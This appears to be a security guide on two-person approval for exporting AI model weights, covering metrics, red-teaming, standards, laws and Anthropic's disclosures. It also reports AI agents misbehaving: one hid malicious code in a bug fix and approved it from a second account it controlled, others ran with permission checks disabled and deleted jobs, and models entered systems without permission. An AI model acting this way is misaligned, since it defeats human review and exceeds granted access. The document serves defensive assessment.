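| Refusal rate | Near zero over hundreds of requests, or lower for senior staff | The gate's automatic checks already reject most bad requests |
| Share of approvals within 30 seconds of opening | More than a few per cent, or any where the rules require a phone call | The approver read the request elsewhere first |
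| Repeated requester and approver pairs | One approver handles far more of a person's requests than the rota predicts | They work the same night shift |
| Emergency uses | A rising count without more incidents, or the same cause twice | A new site has just opened |

A low refusal rate could mean that staff submit few faulty requests or that approvers miss many of them. To find out which, a developer can plant faulty requests and measure the share that approvers catch. Suppose approvers individually review 2,500 requests in a year and refuse 35 for real faults. If they catch 70% of comparable planted requests, they probably received about 50 faulty requests that year and approved about 15 of them.

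Approval speed identifies only the worst cases. In the children's hospital, double-checks averaged more than six minutes and still showed no clear benefit where policy required them. The time between the two approvals is often more informative. If the second approver can see the first vote and regularly responds moments after it, they are probably following the first approver.

To judge whether an approver handles too many of one requester's requests, the developer needs an expected count. If five approvers share the work evenly and one engineer files 40 requests, each approver should handle about eight, and one of them would almost never get 20 by chance. With 50 requesters there are 250 requester-approver pairs, so a few moderately high counts will appear by chance, and the useful response is to reread those requests rather than accuse anyone.

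### Red-team exercises

Planted requests test the approvers, while a red-team exercise tests the whole arrangement. A group with written permission plays the attacker and tries to copy a dummy file out of the protected storage. The file can be as large as the real weights but contain random numbers, so a successful attempt leaks nothing.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, regulators staged a mock attack on each American nuclear plant about once every eight years before September 2001 and about once every three afterwards. Bunn considers such tests enormously valuable for finding weaknesses, but warns that they are never fully realistic because the defenders know when one is happening. He also wants people outside the guard force to design the tests that measure shirking, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. A developer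 should keep the team that built the gate from choosing what the red team may try, and should tell only the few people who would need to call off a real emergency response about the test.

Tests also become less thorough over time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reported that retired general Larry Welch, who led the Minot study, told senators the scope of nuclear inspections had become "too thin". Some inspections had required a base to prepare only one aircraft. A similarly narrow test for model weights would always target the newest storage system and never the backups or a partner's site.

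A developer should worry nearly as much when the gate blocks the dummy file and nobody notices as when the file gets out, because a real attacker could keep trying. The time from the first attempt to the first human response is therefore worth recording. If a developer set its egress limit on the assumption that staff would notice a leak within seven days, and the exercise shows that they take ten, it has to lower the limit or improve its monitoring. If the same weakness appears in two consecutive exercises, it wasn't fixed after the first report, and someone senior should have to explain why.

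## What security standards and laws ask for

A developer may have to show its two-person rule to an auditor, a customer or a regulator, who will need a written requirement to compare it with. Some security standards require a second approver, but they bind a company only if a contract, a government agency or the company itself adopts them. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require one.

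### Dual authorization in NIST's catalogue

The best-known wording is in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls from the U.S. standards agency NIST. Control AC-3 covers the enforcement of access rules, and AC-3(2) is an optional addition to it called dual authorization. The current text, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, calls for an organisation to enforce dual authorization for the privileged commands or other actions it chooses.

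An organisation that listed only "deleting audit logs" as needing two-person approval would meet AC-3(2) and still let one engineer copy every checkpoint. Anyone told that a developer complies with AC-3(2) should therefore ask to see the list. For weights, it should cover at least the operations that need approval each time, such as copies to a new destination. NIST's guidance requires the approval of two authorised people but doesn't specify whether the requester can be one of them, so it is worth asking about that too.

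The guidance is also the source of the SL5 draft's cautions about collusion and about emergencies that threaten the public or the environment. *AC-3(2)*, published by the security software company Tenable, appears to use an older wording, under which organisations do not require dual authorization in such emergencies. The older wording also has no caution about collusion. A developer that copied its emergency procedure from it may have a blanket exemption where NIST now expects organisations to use their judgement.

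NIST also publishes baseline sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and none of them includes AC-3(2), dual authorization. According to myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, the U.S. Department of Defense's requirements for cloud services include it only at Impact Level 6, which covers classified information up to Secret. Certification against a general baseline therefore doesn't show that a system requires a second approver. RAND's SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the U.S. government's strictest standard set of controls for cloud services that handle unclassified data. FedRAMP High builds on NIST's high-impact baseline, so a developer could pass it and still let one person export a model.

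NIST's SP 800-172 gives organisations less discretion. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, requirement 3.1.1e calls for dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations that affect controlled unclassified information, a category of government information that contractors must protect. Model weights would count only if the government treated them as such information, for instance because it had paid for the model. The Pentagon's top certification for contractors, which RAND wants SL3 organisations to meet in future, includes only 24 of SP 800-172's requirements, and 3.1.1e isn't one of them.

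The Art of Service also maps 3.1.1e to 33 controls in 17 other frameworks and suggests using evidence for those controls as a starting point for 3.1.1e. Some of the matches are loose. One is the segregation of duties control in the international standard ISO 27001, which a company can meet by having one person write software and another install it, even if each can copy the weights alone. Another is a control on avoiding standing access, which a company can meet with just-in-time access, without involving a second person.

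*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a NIST project to produce overlays for AI, which are selections from the catalogue adapted to a particular use. The overlays will cover model weights, among other components, and one of the five planned is for AI developers. As of October 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but listed no draft for developers. Until one appears, developers have to decide for themselves what AC-3(2) should cover.

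### RAND's security levels

The advice to keep copies of the weights in few places and give few people access to them goes back at least to RAND (2024), and later guidance repeats it. At SL3, reducing the number of people with authorised access is a critical component, and the overview lists multi-party authorization, security reviews and tight control of the interfaces to the weights as examples of protocols for sensitive interactions.

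RAND offers its benchmarks as information for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims to "meet SL3" under the 2024 report is therefore judging its own security. The experts RAND interviewed agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which measures matter most, and their views diverged further at the higher levels, so the interviews give little help with setting priorities. The benchmarks are evidence that experienced people would include a second approver, but not of how much protection it adds.

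RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so the higher levels depend less on any single control. An approval gate can count as only one layer, and an egress limit counts as another only if different people control it. At SL5, RAND also calls for supervised access for everyone and data-transfer policies strict enough that even people approved to work with the weights can't take large amounts of data, including a copy of the weights, out of the room.

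In August 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3*, which lists 262 controls for SL3. They are adapted from SP 800-53 to suit model weights and address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. The published summary mentions neither dual authorization nor a maximum number of people with access. The set is roughly a quarter of NIST's catalogue, so it may not include AC-3(2). A developer that adopts the set should check whether the full list includes AC-3(2) and, if so, which operations it covers. If it is missing, the developer can add it, since the 2024 report already recommended multi-party authorization at this level.

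RAND estimates that adding the whole set in stages takes six to 12 months. An approval rule for exports probably takes less time, but finding every copy of the weights and everyone who can access one has to come first, and the NSA's experience suggests this can take longer than managers expect.

### The draft standard for SL5

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes furthest in applying AC-3(2) to weights. Organisations still write their own list of protected actions, but the draft calls for emphasis on operations that involve "covered models" or the cryptographic keys that protect them. Operations on weights must include a specially vetted custodian from the top of a five-tier scale of staff sensitivity.

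A covered model is one that passes a capability threshold set by its developer, so two companies could both follow the draft and apply the rule to very different models. A buyer or regulator should ask which models a company has designated before asking how it protects them.

Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly by the weakness of private background checks, since a second person guards against anything the vetting missed about the first. They want every employee to complete a disclosure form modelled on the U.S. government's security clearance form. The top two tiers add interviews with the employee and with references, and the company would rescreen custodians every 13 months. But a company can't search government records the way an intelligence agency can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. Because both people go through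 the same vetting, a foreign agent who knows how to pass it may also be able to place a colleague.

Thiergart and colleagues use the name Red Zones for areas where two authorised people must always be present. Only top-tier custodians may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including staff one tier below, must have a custodian with them continuously, and the company logs what they do.

These rules may conflict with the aim of having few custodians. All equipment on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, and so must the places where staff use that network, including remote offices. Read literally, the rules would require a researcher who only runs experiments on the network to have either the highest clearance or a permanent escort. A developer with 300 such researchers could clear them all, which would create a very large group of custodians, or pay for many escorts. If "at all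 times" means around the clock, each zone also has two posts to fill, for a total of 336 hours a week. That takes about nine people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and illness. A later version could solve most of the problem by dividing Red Zones into rooms where people can reach weights and rooms where they can't.

Custodians would also handle the largest transfers. The draft bans direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites, and it requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for the encrypted drives that carry data above the outbound limit. A sensible safeguard would be the military rule for key material, under which two people stay with the material constantly. The drive and its decryption key should also travel separately, as the files and key did in Ines's export.

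Version 0.1 is a draft from March 2026, and its publisher, the non-profit SL5 Task Force, expects to change it significantly. It covers only measures that developers have to plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips, because the group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements name Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security. They also name former security chiefs Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and Phil Venables of Google Cloud, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. According to the draft, being listed doesn't imply endorsement of all its contents, so the acknowledgements don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI has accepted the rule.

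Clinton, Bolina and Venables also appear in the acknowledgements of RAND's 2024 report. Because some of the same people advised on both documents, the documents' agreement that weights need a second approver is weaker evidence than if two separate groups had reached that view.

### The EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter is more specific about weights than either American statute. Signatories agree to keep a secure register of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights. They also agree to authorise only the people and software that need access, to audit that access at least every six months, and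 to limit access outside hardened interfaces to as few people as necessary.

None of this requires a second approver. A signatory could keep a perfect register, cut its list to 12 people and let each of them export a model alone. The chapter does require signatories to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, so a regulator could reasonably ask a company without a second approver how it stops one dishonest person on that list. The company may answer with other measures, because the chapter accepts alternatives that achieve the same objective. The commitment no longer applies once a company has published the weights or securely deleted them.

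California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computation. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum strength for those practices, so its requirement for the practices themselves is even weaker than the EU's "adequate" standard.

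SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every export of weights, an export by one person acting alone could violate the law. The statute thus makes a voluntary rule enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to describe the rule vaguely. Companies may redact details from the published version to protect their security, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what they promised.

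New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and like that law, it requires a published framework but not a second approver. A company that operates in both states could probably write one framework for both, and if that framework promised two approvers, the promise would bind the company in both states.

The three regimes also differ in what a company must report after a theft. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. California counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company has no duty under that provision to report a theft that harms no one. When a report is required, the deadline is usually 15 days. New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.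 A company can meet these deadlines only if it notices the theft, and a gate with good logs can help it do so even when the gate fails to stop the theft.

### Export in the legal sense

Export-control law covers different acts from an approval gate. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that the U.S. Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 about its Mythos and Fable models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including to a foreign person anywhere in the world, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, and it switched the models off for everyone.

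According to Cyber Security News, the directive covered four acts: taking the model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a single foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology in this last way is a "deemed export", treated as an export to that person's home country. U.S. regulations generally don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so checking only for citizenship would misclassify some staff.

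The table applies these rules to weights held by an American developer under a directive like the June one.

| Act | Do the weights leave approved storage? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine replication to an approved data centre in Ireland | No | Yes |
| A foreign researcher in a U.S. office reads the raw weights | No | Yes |
| A U.S. citizen copies the weights to an unapproved drive in the same office | Yes | No |
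| Transfer to a partner in Japan | Yes | Yes |
| The Japanese partner passes its copy to another Japanese company | Yes | Yes |

A gate that requires approval only for unusual destinations would let the developer break the law in the first two rows of the table. The first row covers a class approval, under which nobody reviews individual copies, and the second involves no file transfer.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the directive's licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department ended the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

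Lawyers also doubted that the directive was valid. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A related objection, in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that the directive targeted the models themselves and did not identify which of their outputs Commerce meant to control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

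Most of these objections concern people who send text to a model and read its answers. They are weaker for a transfer of weights, because the recipient gets the model files. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and an engineer approving a request can't be expected to know the answer.

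The approval gate can refer the question of whether a transfer is legal to a lawyer. The request form already names the destination and the recipient, so the gate should hold the request for legal review if either is foreign or if either's status is unclear. The request should still need both approvals, because the lawyer doesn't check whether the business needs the transfer or whether the recipient's storage is secure. Each new approved destination and each grant of read access should go through the same legal check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider internal controls that establish users' nationality. The legal team should keep those records and give the gate only a yes or no, since approvers don't need to know their colleagues' nationalities and U.S. law restricts how employers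 may use that information.

A developer should also be able to suspend class approvals by country within hours, because a letter like the one in June applies to a single company and arrives without public consultation. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality in time, but a developer with an accurate list of the people who can reach its weights could sort its staff much faster.

The staff rota needs the same preparation. Under the June directive, a foreign approver could probably have kept voting on requests, which doesn't require seeing the weights, but a foreign custodian who handles the files would have had to stop until the exemption came. If two of a site's five custodians were foreign persons, the other three would have had to cover every shift and every drive for two weeks, and its managers would have been tempted to let one person work alone.

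## What AI developers say they do, and how to check it

Most people assessing a developer's two-person rule can't inspect the system that enforces it, so they start with what the developer publishes. Anthropic has described a second approver for model weights in several documents since 2023. Comparing them shows whom the company expects the rule to stop and how firmly it has promised to keep it.

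### Anthropic's statements from 2023 to 2026

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic recommended that nobody have persistent access to critical systems, and that employees who needed access request it from a coworker for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way, and argued that young AI companies with fewer resources could do the same.

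In October 2024 Anthropic set out its plans for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The plans, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included multi-party authorization and compulsory code review to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". An employee would need a security key, a justification and a colleague's approval. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding.

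Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the approval system as already running, with permissions that expire automatically. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps, without giving a number.

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a shorter entry on this control, which "requires a second employee to approve access requests for model weights" and other sensitive resources. The entry no longer mentions the justification or the time limit. This is probably due to the briefer format, since the report lists security keys and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts as separate controls. According to a footnote to the entry, Anthropic removed some content for public safety.

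Anthropic published the next edition of its risk report in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the 186-page document, the weight-security appendix lists the same ten controls as the February edition, including two-party approval for weight access. Anthropic also withheld caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The only redaction in the February list was attached to the two-party rule, so readers knew that this control came with a qualification, but readers of the August edition can't tell whether it still does.

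| Date | What Anthropic described | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | A coworker grants access for a limited time | Recommendation |
| October 2024 | Security key, justification and employee approval | Non-binding plan |
| May 2025 | The same, with automatic expiry | In operation, with some exceptions and bypasses to its controls |
| February 2026 | A second employee approves access requests | In operation, with some detail withheld |
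| August 2026 | Two-party approval, as one of ten controls | In operation, with caveats on six of the ten withheld |

Anthropic also said in August that protecting weights is getting harder for three reasons. Its new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies in maturity, attackers are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways to misuse its models. These reasons support a stricter approval rule, but the published list of controls didn't grow.

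The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* places model weight security among the "blocking interventions" in the chapter on misaligned AI systems. Anthropic therefore seems to rely on these controls against its own models as well as human thieves.

### Whom Anthropic expects a second approver to stop

Despite their similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. RAND counts insiders among the attackers at SL3. Anthropic's 2025 standard also lists "internal employees" as covered, but a footnote limits this to employees who neither have nor can request access to the systems that process weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The February Risk Report uses the same definition.

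This definition depends on a person's permissions, regardless of their skill at theft. An engineer who can file a request for the weights therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, and the colleague who approves it probably does too. The standard case for a two-person rule is a dishonest employee acting alone, and ASL-3 includes no commitment to protect against that.

Anthropic claims only that a second approver helps protect the weights from a thief who has stolen one employee's login. In 2025 the company wrote that its approval system made "a compromise of any one user account" less likely to expose the weights, and in February 2026 it referred to single points of compromise. The thief could be a criminal group or an employee from another department who has no access of her own, and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers both.

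The two-person rule may well stop some dishonest engineers, but Anthropic doesn't vouch for its ASL-3 protections against sophisticated insiders. It wrote that defending against them needs more investment than it has made so far. According to rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no leading AI developer meets that bar. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, and outsiders have little means of testing it. For a customer worried about insiders, ASL-3 isn't evidence either way.

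Anthropic also widened the exclusion. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described the amendment as minor, but the change was large for theft by an engineer with weight access acting for her own profit, which the policy had appeared to cover and now plainly didn't. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it activated the standard. It may only have written down what it had always meant, but a reader of the earlier text could reasonably have expected broader protection.

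The size of the excluded group depends on how many people can reach the weights. At the invented developer with 900 staff, the audit found 248 people with a route to a readable copy, 30 of them at partner companies. Up to 218 employees, or 24% of the staff, might then count as sophisticated insiders. Oddly, under this definition, giving more people access to the weights reduces the number of people the developer's standard has to protect against.

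Anthropic's own records also give reason for caution about human approval. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, usually asks employees to review commands they haven't already allowed. Anthropic reported in February that this review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never see one. Requests to copy or export weights are rarer and go to a colleague, so approvers may take more care. But they too will almost never see an attempted theft, and an attacker with a stolen login will write a plausible justification.

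AI agents add a newer threat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with models whose usual safeguards were off. In the most serious case, according to rud.is, an agent on the live internet tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the fix. An administrator could use the same trick to approve his own request, so a developer should test its approval process against agents as well as people. A company that issues hardware keys is, however, much harder to fool than an open-source project that accepts new accounts from strangers.

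### Staff at cloud and data-centre partners

In February Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each cloud service presumably needs a copy of the weights on machines that the provider runs. The provider's administrators may be able to reach those machines without an Anthropic employee's approval.

People who follow AI safety have argued online about whether these administrators fall under the ASL-3 standard, and so whether Anthropic meets it. On one reading, the staff and executives of a data-centre provider aren't insiders, because the policy covers them under vendors, supply chains and third-party environments. The exclusion for sophisticated insiders then doesn't apply, and Anthropic has to show that a partner's site meets the same criteria as its own. On the other reading, anyone with access to a machine that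 processes weights is a sophisticated insider, whichever company employs them, and Anthropic has promised nothing about them.

An Anthropic employee replied that their impression was that the company was highly protected against the groups the standard covers and broadly in line with its letter and spirit. The employee took those groups to include partner staff who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. They added that the judgement wasn't theirs to make and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They also said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

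The reply settles the case of a technician who walks up to a server rack, but not that of an administrator whose ordinary job includes control over the software beneath Anthropic's systems. If her permissions would let her read the weights but nobody intended her to, it is unclear whether the partner has "authorised" her to access them. Anthropic could largely end the dispute over that word by publishing a definition that covers partner staff by role.

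In 2025, Anthropic published a list of requirements for its partners, including multi-party code review, insider threat protections, audit logging and approval controls for model deployments. These controls are useful, but approving a deployment means agreeing that a model may run at a site, and someone could then copy the files without further approval. A partner could meet the requirements as worded and still have administrators who can each copy the weights alone.

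### From required controls to a promise of equal strength

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions defined safety levels partly by listing required controls. Anthropic came to consider these lists "overly rigid" and dropped them in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. "Specifics may change", but the measures must stay at least as robust.

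There is a good argument for this flexibility. If a developer moved all its researchers to tools that never expose raw weights, still requiring a second approver for each reading session would add little protection, and the staff who maintained that rule could do something more useful. Fixed lists of controls also tempt companies to do only what the wording requires.

The argument against allowing an "equally robust" replacement for a second approver is that outsiders can check whether the approver exists but can hardly check whether the replacement is as robust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and concluded that it rests on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Anthropic's Board has to approve changes, and the company publishes each new version with a record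 of what changed, so outsiders would at least see a change to the policy itself.

The rewrite probably removed less of the commitment to a second approver than this suggests. The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 called for a combination of measures that included "weight access minimization and monitoring", which a company could achieve without a second person. The October 2024 plan listed multi-party authorization but was non-binding. The newer policy adds a duty that could be more useful. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. The February and August editions both describe two-party approval, so the company would have to disclose a decision to drop it.

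That disclosure could take about seven months. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each has a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If the company dropped the rule the day after one coverage date, readers might not learn of it until the next report. Anthropic also decides whether a change is noteworthy. A customer who depends on the rule should therefore have a contract that requires notice within days.

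The policy also has limited legal force. Anthropic states that it addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks where the law's requirements differ from the policy's, so an assessor looking for promises a regulator could enforce should check whether those frameworks require a second approver.

Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry than it commits to doing itself. Once AI systems can replace a developer's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, it recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't do catastrophic harm. The necessary controls would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is mainly about people who bypass the rules on using or modifying models, but letting a chief executive order an export alone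 would be hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic says it hasn't adopted the recommendations unconditionally because a company that paused while rivals carried on could leave the world less safe.

### What outsiders have verified

Outside auditors examined Anthropic's early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, according to Anthropic. The company also held several security certifications in 2025, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period. It hires penetration testers, who attack its systems to find weaknesses. None of this shows whether an auditor has tested the two-party rule. A SOC 2 report covers the controls the company chose to describe to its auditor, so a customer with access to the report can check whether it covers access to model weights.

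The policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Version 3 added a fuller review, in which an expert reads a nearly unredacted Risk Report and can publish criticisms, including whether they agree with the redactions. This reviewer could judge whether the withheld caveats undermine the two-party rule without revealing them to attackers. Anthropic must commission the fuller review only when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company briefs on its risks, can also request one, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it hadn't done so for the August edition.

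METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closer than anyone else on the public record to checking these controls from outside. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of a February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which included an appendix on model weight security. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the report's evidence and reasoning. The reviewers could have learned details that the public version left out, but reading a description of a control doesn't show that it works.

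METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, concluding in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar three-week test of the approval gate for copying or exporting weights would tell outsiders more than another certificate.

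Anthropic's employees can also check its claims. The company shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. An engineer who knows that she can copy a checkpoint alone could compare that with the controls described in the report. This depends on her reading the appendix and being willing to report a gap that may make her own work easier.

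### Safeguards that covered less than their descriptions

Anthropic's August disclosures include several cases in which a safeguard was in place but had a gap that nobody outside the company could have seen. None involved stolen weights, but an approval gate could fail in the same ways.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, to keep its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the safeguard, until April 2026, and about 50,000 people used those platforms. According to rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later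 searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. An approval gate for copying weights would have the same fault if exempting one storage account also stopped logging for that account. An auditor who checked only the gate's log would then find every recorded request properly approved.

In a second case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a weights file doesn't remove the original, so the same gap in logging could hide a theft indefinitely.

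Stated coverage can also vary widely within one system. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of AI models, and according to rud.is, the share of traffic examined ranges from 100% for one category to 0.02% for another. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. A developer that writes "we monitor access to weights" or "a second employee approves access" should be able to say what percentage of access this covers.

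Contractors at a data-labelling company also exploited a software flaw in 2026 to get a key to several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, closed the route the same day and reported that nobody accessed any weights. Separating permission to use the models from permission to read their weights limited the damage.

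These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, since it had no evident obligation to publish most of them. thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, called the August edition a moderately positive surprise, assuming that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst. An assessor should be more worried by a developer that reports no gaps after running complicated controls for three years.

### Reading other developers' statements

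The same checks apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. An assessor should start with each company's current safety framework, its latest security post and the system card for its newest model (the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards), then compare them with the previous versions. Wording from before the summer of 2026 needs particular care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems without permission, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Either company may have changed its access rules since these incidents.

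Some access controls named in such documents don't require a second person's approval, so a developer can implement all of them well and still let one engineer export a model. "Least privilege" and "need to know" mean that few people have access. Software may grant "just-in-time access" automatically. "Role-based access" means that a job title determines who gets in.

Google's engineers have described how the company uses multi-party authorization and reviewed code to protect its production systems in general, and Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed limiting how many people have unilateral access to weights. Even together, these statements do not show that a two-person rule applies to Gemini's weights today, so an assessor still needs a statement that it does. Similarly, the draft SL5 standard names OpenAI's head of security in its acknowledgements, but this does not show that OpenAI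 follows the standard.

For Meta, the assessor first has to establish which models' weights the company has not released, because a two-person rule matters only for those. For Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the assessor needs separate answers about the companies' own models and the models they host for other developers. A cloud company may guard its own weights carefully but give its administrators broader powers over customers' machines, or the reverse.

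At xAI, an assessor should ask who is responsible for the two-person rule on copying or exporting weights. thezvi reports that Elon Musk said xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. The remark was about AI safety rather than the security of weights, and xAI may have a capable security team. But the rule needs a named owner who is responsible for the list of approvers and any open exceptions.

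A company that has published little may still have a strict rule. Security teams have reasons to keep details private, and Anthropic cites public safety as its reason for several redactions. But a developer can show a confidential assessor what it won't publish. If the assessor gets no answers even in private, that is some evidence that the rule is weak or missing.

### An assessor's checklist

The middle column of the table gives Anthropic's public answers, as far as its own documents and published accounts of them show. An assessor can replace these with another developer's answers.

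| Question | Anthropic's public answer | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations need a second person? | Requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources | The full list, and every account that can reach weights without filing a request |
| Which attackers should the rule stop? | Non-state attackers and insiders without access to systems that process weights | A written answer on one dishonest engineer who has access |
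| Who can change the rule? | Extra review for some code changes, with Claude helping to review routine ones | Everyone who can alter the approvers, the destinations or the gate's code, and the approvals each change takes |
| How many people could take a readable copy alone? | No figure | A dated count that includes administrators and people who write job code |
| How often do approvers refuse? | No figure | A year's requests and refusals, and the share of planted bad requests that approvers caught |
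| How often do staff bypass the gate? | No figure, though the company was reducing exceptions in 2025 | Each emergency use, who reviewed it, and all open exceptions with their end dates |
| What happens at partner sites? | Partners need equivalent controls, including approval for deployments | Which roles at each partner could reach unencrypted weights, and who last tested this |
| Who outside has tested the rule? | Audits of the early design, certifications and penetration tests | The report of someone who tried to take a dummy file using one compromised account |

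Anthropic's February wording covers "access requests", but a program or administrator with standing permission never makes a request. The company reports a separate control that keeps staff from writing weights to storage outside an approved area. That control could limit the harm from standing access, so an assessor should ask who decides which storage is inside the area. If one cloud administrator can add a storage account to the approved area, she can export a model alone without breaking the wording of either control.

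Written answers to the third question should state whether an AI system can count as a reviewer. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude helped with routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files. A year or two later, AI agents may write most changes and review many of them, so the assessor should pick ten recent changes to the gate's code and ask which humans read each one.

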